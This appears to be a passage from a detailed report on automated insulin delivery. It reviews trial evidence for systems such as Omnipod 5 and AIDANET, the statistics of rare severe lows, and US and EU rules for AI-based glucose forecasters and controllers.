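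*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (2025) reports a better result from a trial outside the seven. The trial enrolled 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin and had poor glucose control. For 12 weeks, half received weekly recommendations for their background and mealtime doses, and half used a calculator that did not adapt. HbA1c, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over two to three months, fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the recommendations and from 8.6% to 8.5% without them. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.75, so the true effect could range from trivial to substantial. Because this system adjusts a person's settings only once a week, it can average out an unusual day, which a forecast used to set a single bolus cannot do.

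### Automated dosing: Omnipod 5

Evidence for automated insulin delivery in general is much stronger. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (2025) pooled randomized trials conducted outside hospital and found that advanced hybrid systems improved glucose control compared with ordinary pumps, with no sign of harm. It rated the certainty of the evidence from very low to high, depending on the treatment. Most of this evidence concerns conventional controllers.

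The Omnipod 5's controller uses model predictive control and adapts to the person's recent insulin use. Its forecasts come from a comparatively simple model of how insulin affects glucose, not from a large trained network.

Insulet tested automated insulin dosing under supervision before moving to home use. According to the FDA, 36 people used automated dosing for two weeks in a first study. The first 16 spent two days in a hotel or rented house with staff present before going home. The other 20 could start at home only after the first 16 had all finished the supervised stay. Staff received remote alerts throughout, and no one had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis.

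The main study behind clearance followed 240 people aged 6 to 70 for 13 weeks at home. It had no separate control group, so it compared each person's results with those from two weeks on their previous treatment.

| Measure | Ages 6–13, before | Ages 6–13, Omnipod 5 | Ages 14–70, before | Ages 14–70, Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 7.67% | 6.99% | 7.16% | 6.78% |
| Time in range | 52.5% | 68.0% | 64.7% | 73.9% |
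| Time in range, midnight to 6 a.m. | 55.3% | 78.1% | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| Median time below 70 mg/dL | 1.38% | 1.48% | 2.00% | 1.09% |

The children spent almost four more hours a day in the target glucose range, with no meaningful change in low glucose. The improvement was largest overnight, when there are no meals and the controller can manage glucose with small adjustments.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the training, the regular contact with staff, or the extra care people take when they are being studied. Those effects would explain little of the 23-percentage-point overnight improvement in children, who were asleep, but could explain much more of the daytime change in adults. The participants were also a favorable group, since nearly all had used a CGM, about 90% had used a pump, and people with an HbA1c of 10% or more could not join. Randomized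 comparisons of the system have followed.

### Fully automated dosing: FCL@Home

*Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) reports the FCL@Home trial, which tested the University of Virginia's AIDANET without any meal announcements. The plan, listed by Epistemonikos as *Fully Closed Loop at Home (FCL@Home)*, was for 36 people aged 14 to 60, half of them with a high HbA1c, to spend five days in a hotel and a week at home with remote monitoring. It also included a two-week control period on usual treatment.

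Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* reports that time in range was 6 percentage points higher than with usual care, and average glucose was 14 mg/dL lower. People who started with an HbA1c above 8% gained about 13 percentage points of time in range. Most of the benefit came from less time with high glucose at night. Nobody had to give a manual bolus, and total insulin use was similar.

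Glucose was harder to control during exercise. In 82 supervised sessions, it fell below 70 mg/dL on 16 occasions, but never below 54 mg/dL. Each time, the participant had to stop and take sugar. Insulin delivered before a session keeps acting even if the system stops delivery when exercise begins. Some participants also reported less flexibility and feeling less in control, which time in range does not measure.

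Usual care in the comparison was a hybrid system for some participants and a pump and sensor without automation for others. Participants spent five of the twelve days in a hotel, where food and activity differ from those at home. Another randomized trial, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AIDANET At Home Study*, compares AIDANET's fully automated, hybrid and mixed modes with participants' own automated systems.

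Whether FCL@Home counts as evidence for machine learning depends on how broadly the term is used. Cobry, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in Day and Night Glycemic Outcomes*, call the system "AI-based", and Type1Better describes models, estimates and personal history. Both the original AIDANET and its miniature network copy model insulin's effects with physiological equations. The trial supports using such a controller to automate mealtime insulin, but provides little support for using a network that learned insulin's effects from patients' records.

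### Rare events

Trials of this size can measure time in range, but not the rate of the events people fear most. Suppose severe lows happen at a constant rate of *r* per person-year. The chance of seeing none in *T* person-years is $e^{-rT}$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing none is the one for which

$$e^{-rT} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

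With no severe events in 300 person-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 per 100 person-years, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 users would have 1,000 severe events a year.

Few studies come near 300 person-years. The 37 people in the ABC4D trial used the system for 12 weeks each, or at most 8.5 person-years in total, so even no severe events would be compatible with a rate of 35 per 100 person-years. The 36 people who used AIDANET for 12 days contributed 1.2 person-years, and no events there would be compatible with a rate of 250 per 100 person-years. In studies this small, "safe" can only mean that nothing went obviously wrong.

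Severe lows were too few in these studies to estimate their rate precisely. The Omnipod 5 study had three in about 60 person-years, or 5 per 100 person-years, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 15. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports 1.82 severe lows per 100 person-years with Medtronic's automated systems. That rate must come from a single event, because 129 people followed for six months contribute at most 65 person-years. The true rate could be nearly five times as high.

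A randomized trial comparing two systems would need roughly 2,400 people in each arm for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in severe lows from 2 to 1 per 100 person-years. Developers are unlikely to run such a trial for each new version of a forecaster. Time below 54 mg/dL can replace severe lows as the outcome because it is common enough to measure, but it would miss a software fault that has no effect for months and then causes a large bolus.

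Use after release can supply the missing person-years. A product with 100,000 users accumulates 300 person-years in little more than a day. Harm is harder to count, because injury reports are incomplete and rarely come with the number of users. Pumps and phones already log each day of use and the software version. Manufacturers could publish the total days of use for each version alongside the injury reports, and closely follow a random sample of users to estimate how many events go unreported.

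## What regulators require before approval and after changes

Trials are too small to measure the rarest harms, so regulators also examine how a manufacturer designs a device, how the device handles faults and what the manufacturer must do after release. In the United States, the FDA does this separately for each part of an AID system.

### Separate US rules for each part

| Part | US rule | What the manufacturer has to show |
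|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 21 CFR 862.1355 | readings meet numerical accuracy limits |
| Controller | 21 CFR 862.1356 | doses are safe with the sensors and pumps it works with |
| Pump | 21 CFR 880.5730 | the pump reliably carries out a separate controller's commands |
| Dose-advice software | 21 CFR 862.1358 | recommendations are clinically valid |

Because the rules are separate, one company's controller can work with another company's sensor. FDA's *Product Classification* describes the controller as a software device that takes readings from the sensor and raises or lowers the pump's delivery.

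US law automatically puts a new type of device in class III, the strictest class. In July 2019, Tandem asked the FDA to put Control-IQ in a lower class. That December, the agency placed controllers in class II, subject to special controls. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) lists these controls. The manufacturer of a later controller can use the 510(k) process, which requires showing that the device is substantially equivalent to a cleared one and meets the same controls. The device can use new technology if that technology does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The rule includes no test for whether replacing a short physiological equation with a large neural network would raise such questions, so the FDA would have to decide.

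### What the controller rule requires

The manufacturer needs clinical data that represent the intended users and the situations they will meet. The label must warn against use in children unless evidence shows that they can use the device safely. If the controller works with several insulins, the manufacturer needs data on each one or a clinical reason for leaving some out. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to collect data after release to look for rare adverse events.

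A human-factors study must show that intended users can operate the device safely, for example when they respond to an alarm or switch to manual mode. Regulators also require a training plan for users and health professionals.

The manufacturer must specify the performance required of connected sensors and pumps. Unless the FDA accepts an alternative, the controller may take readings only from a cleared integrated CGM and may command only a pump cleared for use with separate controllers. The manufacturer must also provide specifications for the device that runs the controller. This is easier for the Omnipod 5, which runs automated dosing on the pump, than for a phone whose operating system another company updates.

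Treatment must stay safe when a connection fails and when it returns. Suppose a controller commands 0.3 units of insulin and loses contact before the pump confirms the dose. If the controller treats the dose as undelivered and repeats the command, the wearer may get 0.6 units. If it treats the dose as delivered, the wearer gets at most 0.3 units too little. Tests must show that the system handles and records such events correctly.

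The controller must also keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. This requirement covers a reading of 900 mg/dL, but not a falsely low reading that is within the bounds.

The manufacturer must link every hazard to a control and to a test of that control in the final design, including any compressed model.

The controller must log its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms, users' responses to alarms, and lost or restored connections. Investigators can then establish what the controller ordered and what the pump confirmed, but they might not be able to tell why the controller chose a dose, because the minimum list omits the model's inputs and forecasts.

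Finally, the rule requires a safe way to update the software and a plan for the companies involved to share complaints and investigations. Without such a plan, a wearer with unexplained low blood glucose might have to work out whether the sensor, controller or pump was at fault before anyone investigated.

### Software that recommends a dose

*21 CFR 862.1358*, reproduced by Innolitics, covers software that recommends insulin changes. This includes calculators that help health professionals adjust pump therapy and calculators that use CGM data to suggest a dose. The software must not be intended for automated dosing.

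The manufacturer must describe the inputs, including how many data points the software needs and over what period, and explain how the software generates recommendations. The manufacturer must also provide robust data to support the recommendations' clinical validity, justify the sensor accuracy it requires, show that users interpret the recommendations correctly, and reduce the risk from dosing errors to a clinically acceptable level. The label must explain what could disrupt the recommendations. The rule's example is a change of time zone, which could make software apply breakfast settings in the middle of the night.

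These requirements come closer to requiring interpretability than anything in the controller rule, but they still fall well short. A user can correctly interpret "4.8 units" without knowing anything about the model, and no one can tell from a description of a neural network's structure whether it has learned that insulin lowers glucose. Neither rule seems to cover software that only displays a forecast.

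### Whether to test the forecaster separately

The controller rule does not mention forecasts, so it sets no numerical limit on forecast error. It also does not require interpretability or a minimum time in range. Many of its standards call for whatever is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so the agency sets the thresholds in each review. This suits a changing technology, but outsiders cannot tell from the rule how well a controller must perform.

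Regulators have good reasons to judge the system only by its results. Forecast error matters to a wearer only if it affects glucose, and a controller that gives small doses and recalculates every 5 minutes can do well with a modestly accurate forecast, as the Omnipod 5 does with its comparatively simple model. A strict limit on RMSE might exclude such a system while admitting a more accurate network that wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose. The limit would be meaningless for a controller that doses without a forecast.

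A trial covers only one version of the software, and safeguards can hide a forecaster's poor performance during the trial. If dose limits correct its mistakes on most days, time in range will look good until a sensor fault or an unusual meal causes an error that the limits don't catch. The FDA already sets numerical limits for sensors, whose readings several controllers may use. A forecaster that several products share should have to meet similar limits.

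Regulators could sensibly require clinical results for a new system and separate forecaster tests after each change, since nobody will repeat a 13-week trial every time a company retrains its model. The FDA could probably do this under the current rule. A manufacturer that lists "forecast too high after a bolus" as a hazard must validate a control for it, and the agency could ask for error rates and insulin-response results as part of the evidence.

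### Changing a model after clearance

Insulet used the ordinary process, a new 510(k), for a recent change to the Omnipod 5. The change lowered the minimum glucose target from 110 to 100 mg/dL and let users stay in Automated Mode after acknowledging a certain alert. Insulet submitted the 510(k) in June 2025, and the FDA (2025) cleared the change on December 3, 176 days after submission.

The clinical evidence was a simulated trial, in which results at the new target were non-inferior to real-world results at the old one. This comparison is fair only if the virtual people's glucose is about as hard to control as real people's. If it is easier, the simulation could fail to show an increase in lows. The public summary gives neither the non-inferiority margin nor the time below 70 mg/dL.

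A manufacturer can include planned changes in its original application through a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorized those changes, the manufacturer can make them without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The plan describes the changes, gives the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

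The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI software is final. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaced one from December 2024. The guidance also covers labeling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

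The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers marketing applications and management over a product's lifetime, has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

Regulation of generative AI is at an earlier stage. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August and plans to issue draft guidance. The guidance could matter for forecasters like the one by Sun and colleagues, in which a language model writes new code for each forecast, so a company can't test that code before release.

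### An example: retraining for a new sensor

Suppose a company trained its forecaster on readings from sensor A and wants its controller to work with sensor B. The two sensors have the same MARD and a typical error of 8 mg/dL, but A's successive errors have a correlation of 0.99 and B's have a correlation of 0.9. Extending a straight line through the last two readings 30 minutes ahead turns those errors into about 11 mg/dL with A and 25 mg/dL with B. A neural network would respond differently from a straight line, but one trained on A could still react too strongly to B's noise.

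A change control plan can probably cover this retraining, provided B is a cleared integrated CGM. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the FDA's draft guidance for products without AI allows a plan to add use with another device, and that the AI guidance takes largely the same position on changes in use.

The plan should state that only the network's weights will change. The network's structure, inputs and prediction horizon would stay the same, and so would the dose limits and intended users. If B sent a reading every minute instead of every 5 minutes, the inputs would change and this plan would no longer apply.

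For the test data, volunteers should wear both sensors at once, so that the old and new versions forecast the same glucose. The volunteers should come from every age group on the label, and none of them should be in the training data. The company should record the readings that B sends to controllers, because the stored log may be smoother. It also has to set the pass marks before it sees any results. The ones below are invented:

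| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60-minute RMSE at least 15% below the no-change forecast in every age group |
| Warnings | more than 75% of adults' lows, with at most two false alarms a day |
| Dangerous errors | forecasts over 60 mg/dL too high are no more common than with sensor A |
| Uncertainty | at most 5% of outcomes fall below the 90% interval, including after a bolus |
| Insulin response | an extra unit lowers the forecast by a plausible amount |
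| Sensor faults | no extra insulin when a false low suddenly ends |
| Final device | the compressed model passes every test on the pump itself |

The amount of data matters as much as the pass marks. If the model gives timely warning of 41 out of 50 lows, or 82%, the 95% interval starts at about 71%, so the company has not shown that the true share is above 75%. If it gives timely warning of 164 out of 200 lows, also 82%, the interval starts at about 77%, and the model passes. If each volunteer has a low every other day, 200 lows require 400 days of wear, such as 40 people for ten days. The company would need somewhat more days than this because one person's lows tend to resemble each other.

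Next, the company should run the whole controller in a simulator with sensor B's error pattern. It could then release the update to a small group and return to the old version if time below 54 mg/dL exceeded a preset limit. The software also has to check which sensor is connected before it loads the weights, since some wearers will switch back to sensor A.

If the retrained model failed, lowering a pass mark or trying a larger network would depart from the plan and probably require a new submission.

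### The European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) governs medical devices, and independent organizations called notified bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class. The regulation puts closed-loop systems in class III, the highest, whereas the United States puts controllers in class II. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and its class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

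The European Commission's *AI Act* adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI-based safety components of products. AI that is itself a medical device also counts if a notified body has to assess it, so a learned forecaster in an AID system would be high-risk. A controller with fixed equations might not count as AI, although its errors could do the same harm.

The Act's duties would apply to a glucose forecaster roughly as follows:

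- **Data quality:** Training and test data must be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Records in which people logged only a fraction of their meals would need a good justification.
- **Transparency:** The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits. Like the US controller rule, the Act sets no minimum accuracy for forecasts, but a manufacturer has to declare a figure.
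- **Human oversight:** People must be able to override or stop the system. Nobody can approve 288 doses a day, so in practice this means clear alarms and an easy switch to manual mode.
- **Robustness:** The system must withstand faults and attacks. If it keeps learning after release, the manufacturer must also guard against feedback loops. For example, a controller may prevent high glucose by giving extra insulin after dinner. A model retrained on those records could learn that dinner hardly raises glucose, and then forecast too little need for insulin.

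These duties do not apply to medical devices yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. The new date for AI in medical devices is August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so a manufacturer that retrains an older forecaster will have to judge whether the change is significant. The AI Act exempts changes to systems that keep learning if the manufacturer specified those changes in its original assessment, much as a US change control plan does.

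The amendments also narrow the term "safety component" to exclude AI used only for convenience, but AI whose failure would endanger health still qualifies. Software that estimates carbohydrates from a photo of a meal could therefore qualify even if it looks like a convenience, because a wrong estimate changes the bolus.

Notified bodies are to check whether a device meets the Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so manufacturers will not need a separate AI assessment. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties can be limited where device law already gives equal protection.

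A pending reform could reduce the Act's role much further. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to a part of the Act's product list where few of its provisions apply directly. Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal when it voted on December 3, 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients. The concern is reasonable for software that doses insulin, though the association's members earn money from such checks.

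The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, so a manufacturer selling there has to meet medical device law without these added duties.

### How standards turn duties into evidence

Laws require manufacturers to control risks but say little about how to demonstrate it. International standards supply the method.

ISO 14971 covers risk management. The manufacturer lists hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, adds controls, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a dangerously high forecast occurs once in 100 days of use, a dose limit stops 95% of the resulting overdoses, and 1 in 200 of the rest causes a severe low. The risk per day of use is

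$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.005 = 0.0000025$$

With 100,000 users, that is about 91 severe lows a year. If severe lows from all causes occur at 2 per 100 person-years, the same users would have about 2,000 a year, and a trial of ordinary size could not detect the extra 91. The manufacturer therefore has to calculate the estimate from its parts, taking the first number from tests of the forecaster, the second from tests with deliberate faults, and the third from clinical data. ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable number of severe lows, so the manufacturer also has to set and defend that limit.

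IEC 62304 covers the software's life cycle, from written requirements to testing, release and repair. It requires the most detailed work for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury. Insulet tested its 2025 update of the Omnipod 5 to this standard. The standard suits ordinary code better than neural networks, because reading a network's code reveals little about how it behaves. Developers should therefore keep the training data, training settings and weights of every version, as well as the code, so that a faulty model can be reproduced after an injury.

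IEC 81001-5-1 adds security to the software life cycle by requiring the manufacturer to identify possible attacks, test its defenses and repair weaknesses found after release. For a glucose prediction model, the threats include false glucose readings and altered weights in an update. A digital signature lets the device reject weights that did not come from the manufacturer, but it cannot detect mistakes made in training the model.

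Following these standards makes errors easier to find and trace, but it does not establish that a forecast is accurate, because a company can thoroughly document a poor model.

### Do-it-yourself systems

Loop fits these rules poorly because it has no manufacturer in the usual sense. Volunteers publish the code, and each user builds and installs the app. Device law mainly regulates those who put products on the market, so no company has to run a human-factors study, report injuries or recall a faulty version. Many early users also relied on old Medtronic pumps with a security weakness that let other devices send them commands, whereas the controller rule requires secure pairing.

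In 2019, the FDA warned against unauthorized diabetes devices after one user had an insulin overdose. Open code has a safety advantage because anyone can inspect the dosing calculation, which is rarely possible with a commercial controller. But a user can also install an experimental forecaster the day someone publishes it, without a trial or agreed pass criteria.

For volunteer-built systems, the lack of a manufacturer is a bigger obstacle to clearance than the algorithm. Tidepool, a nonprofit, developed a version of Loop and took responsibility for it as the manufacturer, and the FDA cleared it in January 2023. Volunteers could adopt some of the same practices without seeking clearance, such as publishing insulin-response results for every new version and logging the forecast behind each dose. The benchmark by Jeffries and colleagues draws mostly on data from Loop users, so there is plenty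 available for testing a new forecaster before anyone doses with it.
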